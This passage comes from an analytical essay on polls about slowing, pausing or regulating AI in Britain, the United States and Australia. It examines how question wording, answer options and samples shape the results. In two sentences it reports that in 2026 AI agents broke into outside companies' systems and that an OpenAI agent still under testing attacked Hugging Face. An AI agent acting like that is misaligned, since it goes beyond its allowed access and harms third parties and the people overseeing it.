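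Simperl's claim that people want more of these tools is weaker still. Almost half the public (48%) would rather avoid AI-based technologies, and 27% thought AI would improve their lives. More people expected to use AI (43%) than not (26%), but some of them presumably expect to have little choice. Her description fits university students better, since 47% of them thought AI was positive for the UK, compared with 28% of the general public.

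In the same press release, Bobby Duffy, who directs the Policy Institute at King's, read the results differently. He thought the public's instinct was to move more carefully, and pointed to the majority who put regulation and the protection of jobs ahead of fast adoption. He added that many people did not yet have firm views. His reading fits the figures better than Simperl's. Simperl spoke as one of "those of us building and deploying AI", and people in that field would naturally prefer to hear that the public wants better tools rather than fewer. Duffy's reading also leaves open how much of this caution people want from the companies building AI and how much from the employers adopting it.

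### "Rules, not bans"

Dessewffy's conclusion covers the most countries but has the least published support. His article on the Mandate survey gives figures on how people judge AI's effects, how often they use chatbots and whether they would welcome a data centre nearby. It gives none on regulation, slowing or bans and doesn't quote the questions, so readers cannot tell whether respondents could choose a slowdown, or what share preferred rules.

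The figures Dessewffy does report differ by region. In Britain, where only 37% use a chatbot weekly, 46% said AI's effects on society were already negative, as did 50% in the United States, compared with 35% in continental Europe. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* describes a similar divide in a separate survey. He concluded that the English-speaking publics wanted to restrain a technology they already considered harmful, while continental Europeans wanted guardrails around one they were undecided about. Restraint is close to a slowdown, so even on his account, the view that people want safety rules instead fits continental Europe better than Britain.

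The continental evidence is weak too. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, Poland, France, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or had no opinion. Dessewffy treats this as a chance for governments to write good rules before attitudes harden. Their answers could just as well mean that many of these people have not thought about either rules or a slowdown.

He also makes the case look stronger than it is by arguing against a total ban, which would take away tools that people use and like. Campaigners ask for much less. Neither PauseAI's treaty nor ControlAI's prohibition on superintelligence would require anyone to give up an existing chatbot. The polls are supposed to measure support for slowdowns and temporary pauses, which fall between writing rules for AI and banning it altogether.

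Mandate runs a quarterly survey programme in several countries, part of which the Center for Digital Action has described. At least one Mandate employee has used its research for political advice, citing its data in Green European Journal's *Polanski, Mamdani and the Others* to argue that left-wing economic populism could win broad support. Dessewffy, also writing for the left, warned European progressives against a culture war in which they would be associated with fear of AI and the right with the future. He urged them to embrace the technology, protect workers and write the rules. He thought a total ban would be easy to demand but a bad policy to campaign on. That may be sound electoral advice, but parties often avoid policies that most voters would support, because few people base their vote on them or because opponents can make them sound frightening.

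## The case that the answers mostly reflect the question

Sceptics think many respondents have never considered how fast AI should advance, and form an answer on the spot from whatever the question mentions. Polls would then find public demand for proof of safety when the question mentions it, and worry about China when the question mentions China. Most commentators, whether they read the polls as support for a slowdown or for safety rules, assume instead that respondents already had an opinion about the pace of AI.

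There is some evidence that people hold their views on AI loosely. In King's College London's British survey, between a quarter and a third of respondents answered "don't know" to each of several general statements about AI. In the United States, Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 72% of adults worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all, and it cautioned that questions like its own might produce "pseudo-opinions". A commenter on *New survey*, an online discussion of early American polling, argued that the public had no opinions yet on the risk of extinction from AI, so measurements of them would "entirely depend on framing".

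If answers depended entirely on how the question was worded, a pollster could turn a majority for slowing AI into a minority just by rewording it. A split-sample experiment can test this by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the question. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than sampling error must come from the wording. No pollster outside the United States appears to have published such an experiment on pausing or slowing AI. The sceptics' case therefore relies on experiments about other subjects, a few American tests on AI, and comparisons between polls that differ in more than their wording.

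### Answers without opinions

The idea that people answer survey questions without having opinions comes mainly from the American political scientist Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Only about 65% of people stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Answers from 1956 also predicted those of 1960 about as well as they predicted those of 1958, whereas gradual changes of mind would probably have made the 1960 answers harder to predict. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on the question and the rest were answering more or less at random.

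The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill almost nobody could have heard of, in experiments collected in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 30% gave an opinion. When interviewers explicitly offered "no opinion" as an answer, this fell to about 10%.

Other researchers interpret this sort of evidence more generously. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions would make answers unstable even among people with real views. John Zaller suggested in 1992 that most people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind first. Someone may hope that AI will find tumours earlier and fear that it will take their job, and the wording of a question can bring either to mind. This seems a better description of opinion on AI than random answering, because most people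 now have some experience of AI. A large wording effect would then be a sign that people have mixed feelings about AI rather than none.

### Agreeing with the statement

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, is the simplest way that a question's wording can shape the answers. Schuman and Presser asked one group of Americans whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and 60% did. In a second group, 57% agreed with the reverse statement. When a third group had to choose between the two explanations, 46% blamed individuals and 54% blamed social conditions. A poll using only the first statement would have found a clear majority for a view that most people rejected when offered the alternative.

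An American survey of 1,099 adults from May to July 2023 included a similar pair of statements on AI: "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development" (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% of those with an opinion agreed with the first and 37% with the second. The figures add up to 108%, so some people agreed with both.

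Acquiescence doesn't change the conclusion here, because there is a majority either way. In response to the second statement, 63% of those with an opinion did not oppose regulation that slows AI, compared with the 71% who supported it in response to the first. The format changed the result by about eight points.

The highest British figure on AI safety also comes from asking people whether they agree with a single statement, without offering an opposing one. In late 2025, a poll for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, asked 1,928 UK adults whether they agreed that companies should not roll out AI products "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 89% agreed. True support is probably lower, though the question format would have to add 39 percentage points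 to turn 50% support into 89%.

### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 the American researcher Donald Rugg published the best-known experiment on question wording. When one group was asked whether the United States should *forbid* public speeches against democracy, 46% said it should. When another group was asked whether it should *allow* them, 62% said it should not. Forbidding speeches and not allowing them have the same legal effect, but support for not allowing them was sixteen points higher. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and still found a gap, although far fewer Americans by then wanted to suppress such speeches.

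Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed in 1986 that people who don't care much either way are reluctant to endorse action, which both "forbid" and "allow" suggest. These people therefore say no to both questions, so they count as tolerant when asked about forbidding and intolerant when asked about allowing.

Pollsters have not tested this wording effect on AI, but if "prohibit" works like "forbid", it would lower support for a ban. ControlAI used "prohibit" in January 2025, when 60% of Britons favoured prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. It might have found more support for a ban by asking whether companies should be allowed to build such systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's statement that companies should not roll out unproven products uses the gentler "should not".

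### The middle answer and "don't know"

Schuman and Presser also tested the effect of offering a middle answer when they asked whether divorce should be easier or more difficult to obtain. About 22% volunteered that the law should stay the same when the interviewer did not mention that option, and about 40% chose it when the interviewer did. Support for easier divorce fell from 29% to 23%, and support for more difficult divorce from about 45% to 33%, so the balance between the two sides hardly changed.

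The closest evidence on AI from outside the United States is the Australian survey in Minderoo's *AI attitudes report* (2026), where support for strict rules rose from 36% to 69% when a follow-up question removed the balanced option. This was not a split-sample experiment. Unlike in the divorce experiment, the balance between the two sides changed. Strict rules beat minimal rules by about seven to one with the balanced option and about three to one without it. The forced choice made support for strict rules look much broader, but people who picked a side only in the follow-up leaned less heavily toward strict rules than those who had picked one at first.

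Offering "not sure" affects a different part of the result, the share of people who give no opinion. Two American questions about the pace of AI from early 2026 give a rough idea of the effect. In January, Fox News asked whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and only 1% said they didn't know. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16% were not sure in February.

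| Answer | Fox News, January 2026 | Pew, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too quickly | 59% | 63% |
| About the right pace | 33% | 19% |
| Too slowly | 6% | 2% |
| Don't know or not sure | 1% | 16% |

Slightly more people answered "too quickly" in Pew's survey than in Fox's, even though Pew made it easier not to give an opinion. If people with no opinion had been guessing "too quickly", its share should have been lower in Pew's survey. Instead, fewer people answered "about the right pace", which may be the answer undecided people choose when they feel they must say something. The comparison is loose, because Fox interviewed registered voters and Pew surveyed all adults, and the questions differed slightly. Still, it is some evidence against sceptics' usual assumption that uncertainty inflates support for caution.

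### An argument on one side

A question can also include a reason for only one of the answers. When Schuman and Presser asked whether all workers in a unionised company should have to join the union, about 32% said yes. Support fell to about 23% when the question mentioned the alternative of leaving the decision to each worker.

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked Americans a one-sided question about a pause. The question seemed vulnerable to the same effect because it quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism of this wording, YouGov ran a second poll that month with respondents divided into three groups. Support for a six-month pause was 58% among those given no background information, 61% among those given the letter's argument, and 60% among those given arguments from both sides. A three-point difference would be distinguishable from chance only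 if each group had about 2,000 people. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least among the versions it tried.

The survey by Pauketat and colleagues included YouGov's question and an opposing version in which critics of the letter said that AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits". *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports 69.1% support for a pause after the letter's argument and 65.9% after the critics'. The same people seem to have answered both questions, so some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, which would hide part of the effect of the wording. Even so, about two-thirds supported a pause when the question gave only the case against one.

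Support was lower, at 51%, in the Rethink Priorities poll, which presented both sides and referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000. Rethink Priorities thought this more neutral framing might explain the difference from YouGov's results. But the difference could also come from the poll's neutral answer option, which 20% of respondents chose, or from its use of Prolific, a different online pool, to recruit them.

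In 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked a short and a longer version of a question about the pace of AI development. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 72% preferred to slow AI down in both versions, while the share who preferred to speed it up rose from 8% in the short version to 15% in the longer one. The added detail seems to have led some undecided people to favour speeding up, but changed few minds among those who favoured slowing down.

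### Clauses that matter for AI

The older experiments mostly changed a word or an answer option. Changes in the wording of AI questions often change the proposal too, so differences in the results are harder to interpret. When adding "until proven safe" raises support, some respondents may be reacting to a comforting phrase, while others may prefer a conditional pause to an unconditional one.

A safety condition gives people a reason for the pause and suggests that it will end. It also makes opposition uncomfortable, since saying no may seem like asking for unsafe AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had published the pause letter, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third must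 have supported both. They might have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, but some were probably approving anything that sounded careful.

The conditions also differ in strictness. "Until their safety can be evaluated" is much easier to meet than "until proven safe", and a company might say it had already done so. Few respondents are likely to think about this difference in the seconds they spend on a question, but no pollster has published a test of whether they notice it.

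A fixed length such as six months should make a pause easier to accept, because it limits what would be lost, but it might put off people who think six months is too short to be useful. The American results do not suggest a large effect in either direction. A six-month pause had 58–61% support in YouGov's 2023 experiment, and an open-ended one had just under two-thirds in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. But the surveys were more than two years apart, and public concern could have grown enough in that time to hide a preference for the shorter pause.

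Naming superintelligence seems to make people accept stronger measures. In ControlAI's British poll of October 2023, 57% of respondents supported slowing the increase in AI capabilities and 60% supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI, even though a ban is far more drastic than a slowdown. The figures fit two explanations. Sceptics can say that the phrase "smarter-than-human" frightened people. Campaigners can answer that respondents understood the question, because smarter-than-human AI is the kind that worries them and a general slowdown would also affect AI that they like.

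Many pollsters try to make a question tougher by naming a drawback, usually slower development. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This test is less demanding than it appears, because someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast will see slower development as a second benefit. To find out what people would give up, a pollster would have to name something they want, such as higher wages or a new medical treatment. The King's question that mentioned weaker growth came closer, and 53% favored protecting jobs, compared with the 66% who accepted slower development for the sake of close regulation. But the jobs question was about employers adopting AI, so the two questions differed in more than the drawback they named.

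Mentioning a rival could have a larger effect. In the 1970s Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether the United States should send troops if a situation like Vietnam arose elsewhere. Adding the words "to stop a communist takeover" raised support by around fifteen points. Adding "even if China takes the lead" to a question might similarly reduce support for slowing AI. In Public First's 2024 British poll, support was much the same with China in the question (43%) as without it (40%), but the question about China also replaced "slow" with "responsibly", so the two changes may have cancelled out.

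### The American polls of autumn 2026

Four pollsters asked Americans about the speed of AI in a period of less than three weeks in September and early October 2026. The subject was in the news because AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, the head of Anthropic had called for a slower pace, and President Trump had rejected the idea. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the exact questions and results.

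| Pollster and dates | What respondents judged | Slower or stop; too fast | Current or right pace | Faster; too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% (stop 12%, slow 43%) | 37% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | What US companies should do about powerful AI systems; stopping or slowing would last "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% (stop 30%, slow 47%) | 14% | 5% |
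| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% | 21% | 1% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls differ by 22 points. Sampling error would usually produce a gap of no more than about four, given the margins the two pollsters published. The obvious explanation is the safety condition, since stopping until someone has evaluated a system is a milder proposal than simply stopping. The detailed answers support this explanation. Similar shares wanted to slow development in both polls, but 30% wanted to stop it in Quinnipiac's and only 12% in CBS's.

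The condition also changed the meaning of the other answers. Quinnipiac University included safety evaluation in the options to stop or slow development, but not in the option to continue at the current pace. Respondents who wanted companies to evaluate their systems and otherwise carry on had no option that matched their view. Some of them probably chose the option to slow down, which would help explain why only 14% chose the current pace.

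But the polls also differed in other ways, so this was not an experiment. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", while CBS asked about AI research and development in general, which includes a lot of work that people don't worry about. YouGov uses an online panel, while Quinnipiac normally interviews by telephone, and people may answer a person more cautiously. Quinnipiac also asked about AI threatening human survival. If that question came first, as it does in the published results, respondents may still have been thinking about it when they reached the one on pace. Opinion could also have moved a little in the week between the polls.

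The other two polls show how much support can vary without any safety condition. The Economist's poll found 71% saying that AI was advancing too quickly, sixteen points more than CBS found for stopping or slowing. YouGov conducted both polls, so the pollster cannot explain the gap. The Economist figure covers registered voters and the CBS figure all adults, but this is unlikely to account for sixteen points. A better explanation is that people find it easier to say something is moving too fast than to say what companies should do about it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is a useful check because its panel began with a random sample rather than volunteers. Its figure of 64% is near the middle of the four results.

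To measure the effect of the safety condition, a pollster would need to ask a random half of one sample Quinnipiac's question and ask the other half the same question without its last clause. With 1,000 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. Until someone does this, 22 points is a reasonable guess at the most the condition might add in such a question. Even if it adds that much, a majority of Americans wanted companies to slow down or stop when pollsters didn't mention safety.

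### The other answer on offer

The largest change in support in any of these polls came from changing the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the results of the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, conducted through online panels. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's was preferred by 63%, while 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% preferred the ban and 66% chose the standards.

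A campaigner could accurately quote the 63% and an AI company the 21%, from two questions in the same poll. The gap fits the sceptics' view, but voters with stable preferences could also produce it. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. The figures imply that at least 42% of voters preferred the ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to standards. Their views may have been quite stable, but neither question measured them in full.

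The institute found the same pattern when it asked about banning local data centres, with the ban worded identically in both questions. Support for a ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safety requirements and other protections. An unattractive alternative can therefore act as an argument for the ban. Fewer other differences could explain this gap than the one between CBS and Quinnipiac, because the same pollster asked both questions in the same two days.

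Support for government oversight varied less. Across eight versions of the question, it ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The highest figures in the survey came from agree-or-disagree statements, such as the 82% who agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. People's tendency to agree with statements put to them may have raised these figures, and the AI Policy Institute campaigns on the subject, but none of its rewordings produced a majority for leaving AI alone.

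Wording has a large effect on how many people choose a slowdown over the present pace or over safety rules, but it has not so far created much demand for faster development. When American pollsters offered faster development as a separate answer, between 5% and 15% chose it, and Public First found 10% in Britain. This is the weakness in the strong version of the sceptics' case. If wording determined the answers, somebody should by now have found one that made faster development popular, since industry groups have as much reason to look for it as campaigners have to look for one that made a slowdown popular.

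### British results by wording

British pollsters have used most of these wordings, but usually in separate polls. The results below run from October 2023 to April 2026. Where a result covers more than one answer, the shares are in the same order as the answers.

| What respondents judged | Date | Sponsor and pollster | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing the increase in AI capabilities | October 2023 | ControlAI, YouGov | For; against | 57%; 24% |
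| A treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI | October 2023 | ControlAI, YouGov | For | 60% |
| The pace of advanced AI | 2024 | Center for Data Innovation, Public First | Slow; keep today's pace; accelerate | 40%; 35%; 10% |
| Speed and the lead over China | 2024 | Center for Data Innovation, Public First | Develop responsibly even if China leads; stay at the frontier | 43%; 39% |
| A ban on new AI research | 2024 | Center for Data Innovation, Public First | Do it immediately; bad idea | 17%; 40% |
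| Prohibiting smarter-than-human AI | January 2025 | ControlAI, YouGov | For | 60% |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | January 2025 | ControlAI, YouGov | For | 73% |
| A safety regime, or proof of safety before release | January 2025 | ControlAI, YouGov | For | 87% |
| No roll-out of AI products until proved safe, even if slower | Late 2025 | Ada Lovelace Institute | Agree | 89% |
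| The development of AI | 19 February 2026 | YouGov | Three answers, wording unconfirmed | 79%; 8%; 13% |
| Regulation and speed | April 2026 | King's College London, Opinium | Regulate closely even if slower; develop as fast as possible | 66%; 13% |

The February 2026 result has the largest sample in the table, at 4,668 adults in Great Britain, but it is the least useful. YouGov (2026) asked respondents which of several views on AI development came closest to their own, but the wording of the answers is unconfirmed. If the question was the one YouGov asked in seven EU countries, which offered a choice between effective regulation and encouraging development, then 79% presumably preferred regulation. Even so, that would not show support for slowing AI.

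Some differences in the table cannot come from dates or samples, because they occur within a single poll. In January 2025, support ranged from 60% to 87% among the same respondents, so a headline such as "Britons want to stop AI" depends heavily on which question the writer picked. This range doesn't show that respondents lacked opinions, because the questions were about different policies, and people with firm opinions would also answer them differently.

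Results on superintelligence barely changed between the two ControlAI polls, which were fifteen months apart, so time seems to have had little effect. The wording changed slightly, and opposite effects of time and wording could have cancelled out, but it would be a coincidence for this to happen twice.

The difference that matters most for the debate is between the first and third rows. In ControlAI's October 2023 poll, 57% of Britons favoured slowing the increase in AI capabilities, but in Public First's 2024 poll only 40% wanted to slow advanced AI. If the later poll had been the only one, campaigners could not have claimed a majority. A plausible cause is that ControlAI asked respondents to judge one proposal, while Public First also let them choose to keep today's pace, and 35% did. The divorce experiment suggests that a middle answer like this can easily take a dozen points from one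 side.

Different samples could also explain much of the gap. American polls show how far results can move when the wording hardly changes. When YouGov's pause question included the letter's argument, it got 69% support on 3 April 2023 and 61% in the experiment less than two weeks later. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question in April and estimated 70%. That fifteen-point rise is nearly as large as the seventeen-point gap between the two British polls. Some of the rise may be a real change of opinion, since GPT-4 and the pause letter had appeared in between, but much of it probably came from differences in who answered.

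## Whether slowing is as popular as safety testing

The Ada Lovelace Institute's poll found 89% of UK adults in favour of keeping AI products off the market until they are proved safe, while Public First's found 40% in favour of slowing advanced AI. Part of this 49-point gap could come from differences between the polls rather than from safety testing being more popular than slowing. The polls were more than a year apart and used different samples. In one, respondents agreed or disagreed with a single statement, and in the other they chose between several answers.

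The gap is much smaller when pollsters ask the same people both kinds of question. In ControlAI's British poll of January 2025, 87% supported a safety regime and 73% supported halting the quick development of superintelligence. In Quinnipiac's American poll, 86% supported independent safety standards and 77% supported stopping or slowing. In Australia, 86% wanted a new AI regulator and about two-thirds would support a six-month pause. Safety measures were more popular in all three surveys, by 9 to 19 points, but most people also supported some form of slowing or stopping.

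### Why the figures must come from one sample

People who join an online panel may be more worried about AI than the rest of the population. If so, the same poll will overstate support for both testing and a pause, and much of the error cancels when a reader subtracts one figure from the other. Much of the effect of an alarming news story during the fieldwork cancels too, since it can affect both answers. Readers can't rely on this when comparing polls by different companies, because one panel may be more worried than the other.

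Asking both questions of the same sample doesn't cancel the errors completely. When support for testing is near 90%, it has little room to rise, so a panel more worried about AI than the public can inflate support for a pause by more, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Using one sample also doesn't correct for differences in wording. If only the pause question gives a reason for the policy, some of the difference in support will come from that reason. Question order can matter too, since someone who has just approved a new regulator may feel less need for a pause.

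### The Australian survey of 2024

The Australian figures come from the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), run by researchers at the University of Queensland. Between 18 January and 5 February 2024, they surveyed 1,141 adults from an online panel, with quotas for gender, age group and state or territory.

The researchers then adjusted the results using multilevel regression with poststratification. They fitted a model of how answers varied with sex, age, education and place of residence. The model predicts an average answer for each type of person, such as women in their thirties with a degree who live in Queensland. If the sample has only a few people of one type, the model also draws on the answers of similar people. The researchers then weighted each type's predicted answer by its share of the population in the 2021 census. This method handles small groups better than ordinary weighting,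 but it cannot correct for panel members who are unusually worried about AI.

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which paid for the survey, had an interest in the subject because many effective altruists regard an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most serious risks. Respondents also rated their concern about 14 possible bad outcomes of AI. If they did this before the policy questions, it may have made them more cautious in the rest of the survey.

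In an article for the public, the researchers paraphrased the pause question instead of quoting it, writing that two-thirds of Australians would support a six-month pause on AI development "to allow regulators to catch up". If respondents saw that phrase, the question gave them a reason to say yes and presented the pause as a step towards regulation. If the researchers added it only as an explanation, the two-thirds supported a plainer proposal. Either way, a pause on "AI development" is much broader than what the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted.

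The headline results include no comparable figure for mandatory audits. Respondents chose three priorities for the Australian government from a list, and at least a quarter picked safety audits of AI models before release. Someone could favour audits but think three other things were more urgent, so this figure doesn't measure total support for them. At least a quarter also chose legal liability for AI companies, labels on AI-made content, fewer job losses and preventing human extinction. The most popular priority was preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes, which could justify audits or a pause.

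The closest result to support for safety testing is the 86% who wanted a new government body for AI, similar to the Therapeutic Goods Administration. That agency assesses medicines before companies can sell them in Australia, so a similar AI regulator would presumably test systems before release, though some respondents may have pictured an office that handles complaints. The comparison with the pause is still useful because both proposals are specific government actions and the same people judged both.

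Many Australians who supported the pause did not oppose AI development. About three in ten respondents opposed AI development, while four in ten supported it. Even if every opponent wanted the pause, at least 37% of Australians wanted one without opposing AI development. They may have been unsure about AI and wanted more time, or hoped that it would turn out better if it came more slowly.

### How many people want both

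Australian respondents did not have to choose between a regulator and a pause, so the difference between 86% support for a regulator and 67% for a pause does not necessarily mean that they prefer regulation. Between 53% and 67% supported both. The figure would be 67% if everyone who wanted a pause also wanted a regulator, and it cannot be below 53% because at most 14% did not support a regulator.

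The table shows these two extremes and a middle case where a person's view on one proposal is unrelated to their view on the other. It uses 67% for "two-thirds".

| What respondents supported | Greatest overlap | Unrelated views | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both a regulator and a pause | 67% | 58% | 53% |
| A regulator but no pause | 19% | 28% | 33% |
| A pause but no regulator | 0% | 9% | 14% |
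| Neither | 14% | 5% | 0% |

More than half of Australians supported both a regulator and a six-month pause. Between 19% and 33% supported a regulator but not a pause, and only they fit the claim that people want safety rules rather than a slowdown. Even some of them may have had no opinion on the pause, or thought six months was too short to be worthwhile.

The true overlap is probably nearer the top of the range. If the pause was meant to give regulators time to catch up, most people who wanted it would also have wanted someone to regulate. The researchers hold the individual answers, so they could settle this by counting the respondents who said yes to both questions.

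Chance in sampling cannot explain the gap. For two answers from the same people, the margin of error on the difference is

margin of error = 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

where a is the share who support only the regulator, b is the share who support only the pause, and n is the number of respondents. With 1,141 people, this gives 2.3 points for the greatest overlap and 3.8 points for the smallest. Weighting would widen these margins somewhat, but a gap of 19 points is far outside them.

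Limits on the overlap between two views are less informative when support is lower. Dudley-Nicholson's *Aussies want AI restrictions, though most don't use it* reports a university survey in which 74% of Australians wanted laws to manage the risks of generative AI and most thought developers were moving too quickly. On those figures, as few as about a quarter could hold both views. The survey does confirm that a demand for rules and unease about speed can each have majority support in the same sample.

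### The 2025 survey

Michael Noetel, one of the researchers behind SARA, described a second survey, of 933 Australians. The team compiled its technical report on 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The best-known result is that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel's *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) gives that standard as one death in 30 million flights.

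Noetel's article has no figure for a six-month pause, so it does not show whether support for one has changed since 2024. It does report that, on a tougher question, 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority also supported a fifty-year delay, which many respondents would not live to see end.

These results don't show that Australians prefer a ten-year delay to a six-month pause, because respondents to the delay question were asked to assume that waiting would cut the risk tenfold. Anyone considering a real pause has to guess whether companies would comply, whether other countries would join and whether researchers would use the time well. Someone could accept the ten-year delay on those terms and still oppose a six-month pause that they expected to achieve nothing.

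The team also asked about giving up something valuable for safety, which most pollsters have avoided. Half of respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending people's lives by twenty years. The other half presumably would accept the risk or were unsure. The large majorities for caution may therefore shrink when AI offers great benefits, although the benefits in this question were extraordinary and nobody can promise them.

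About nine in ten respondents said that measures such as mandatory testing of frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would increase their trust in AI. That is around ten points more than the share who supported the ten-year delay. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 70% of respondents must have given both answers. But a question about trust is a weak substitute for a question about support for a policy. A person might trust tested systems more without wanting a law that requires testing, and someone who would never trust AI might still want the strictest testing.

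Noetel was arguing against Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body that wanted AI-specific regulation to be a "last resort". He used the survey to show that people doubted the alternatives. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI was safe. Asked about government regulation of AI, 74% were more worried that there would be too little and 26% that there would be too much. That question allowed no middle answer, but the results are still good evidence that Australians wanted outside checks. They do not show how people would react if a system failed those checks and its developer had to withhold it.

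### When a failed test becomes a stop

A safety-testing rule can have the same effect as a pause. Suppose a law bars companies from releasing an AI system until it passes a safety test. If the system passes, the developer can release it, perhaps a few weeks late. If it fails, the developer has to fix the problem and try again, and if nobody knows how to fix it, the system stays off the market indefinitely. How long the rule delays a release depends on how hard the test is and how good developers are at making systems safe.

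The aviation standard would be very hard for AI to meet if applied literally. Noetel cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, and calculates that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. This ratio is far less certain than the record of air accidents, because the forecasts concern an event that has never happened. But if the ratio is even roughly right, a regulator enforcing the standard would have to refuse the most advanced systems. The 94% who supported the standard would then be demanding a stop, although most of them were probably thinking of airliners, which pass their safety tests.

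Proving that a system meets such a standard would also be difficult. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in 30 million, a developer would need

n = 3 × 30,000,000 = 90,000,000

trials with no failures at all. The trials would also have to resemble the situations that the system will meet in use. Aircraft makers get around this problem with engineering analysis, backup systems and decades of flight records. Nobody has a similar record for a frontier model that is about to be released for the first time.

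"Until proven safe" can therefore mean anything from a short delay to a permanent stop. The phrase also applied to releasing products in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, but to developing advanced AI in the Future of Life Institute's American poll. The table compares these conditions with an ordinary testing rule and a six-month pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter.

| Rule | What stops | What ends the stop | What a developer can still do |
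|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test before release | Release of the system under test | The system passes | Train new systems and use them internally |
| No release until proved safe | Release of new products | Proof of safety | Train new systems and use them internally |
| Six-month pause | Training of the most powerful systems | A date | Sell existing products |
| No development until proven safe | Development of advanced AI | Proof of safety | Sell existing products |

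PauseAI's Australian petition of September 2025 asked separately for mandatory safety evaluations and for a treaty to pause frontier development until global safety mechanisms were in place. Under the first request alone, companies could have kept training more powerful systems indefinitely. According to PauseAI, the industry minister declined in December to commit to either request and pointed to voluntary measures instead.

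The difference between training and release matters most if a system can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 was still being tested, so stopping its training would have prevented the attack, while a ban on releasing unsafe models would not have. But a ban on release does more to protect the public from harmful products that already exist, since a halt to training leaves them on sale.

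Delaying release can also slow development indirectly. AI companies pay for new training partly with income from the models they sell, and investors may invest less if a regulator can hold back the next one. Strict testing would therefore slow frontier AI somewhat, even if the law did not mention training. The size of the effect would depend on how long the tests took, how many systems failed and whether companies could earn enough in countries without such a law.

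The nine-point gap in Quinnipiac's poll is probably so narrow because its answers for stopping and slowing included a safety condition, which overlaps with testing. SARA's 19-point gap between a regulator and a fixed-length pause is probably closer to the real difference. A pollster could measure it better by asking the same people whether companies should have to test a new model, whether they should have to withhold it if it fails, and whether they should stop training stronger ones in the meantime. The drop in support from one question to the next would show how many people wanted testing only if it did not stop a release or further training.

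### A British sample recruited at random

SARA and the other surveys that asked about both safety measures and slowing have mostly relied on volunteers. Britain has a better sample for one half of the comparison, because the AI chapter in the 2025 British Social Attitudes report draws on NatCen's randomly recruited panel. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that 3,513 of the 5,650 panel members invited in October and November 2024 took part, a response rate of 62%. The share of everyone originally approached is much lower, because panel members had already agreed to at least one earlier survey. NatCen interviewed 222 of the participants by telephone, which brought in some people who would not have answered online.

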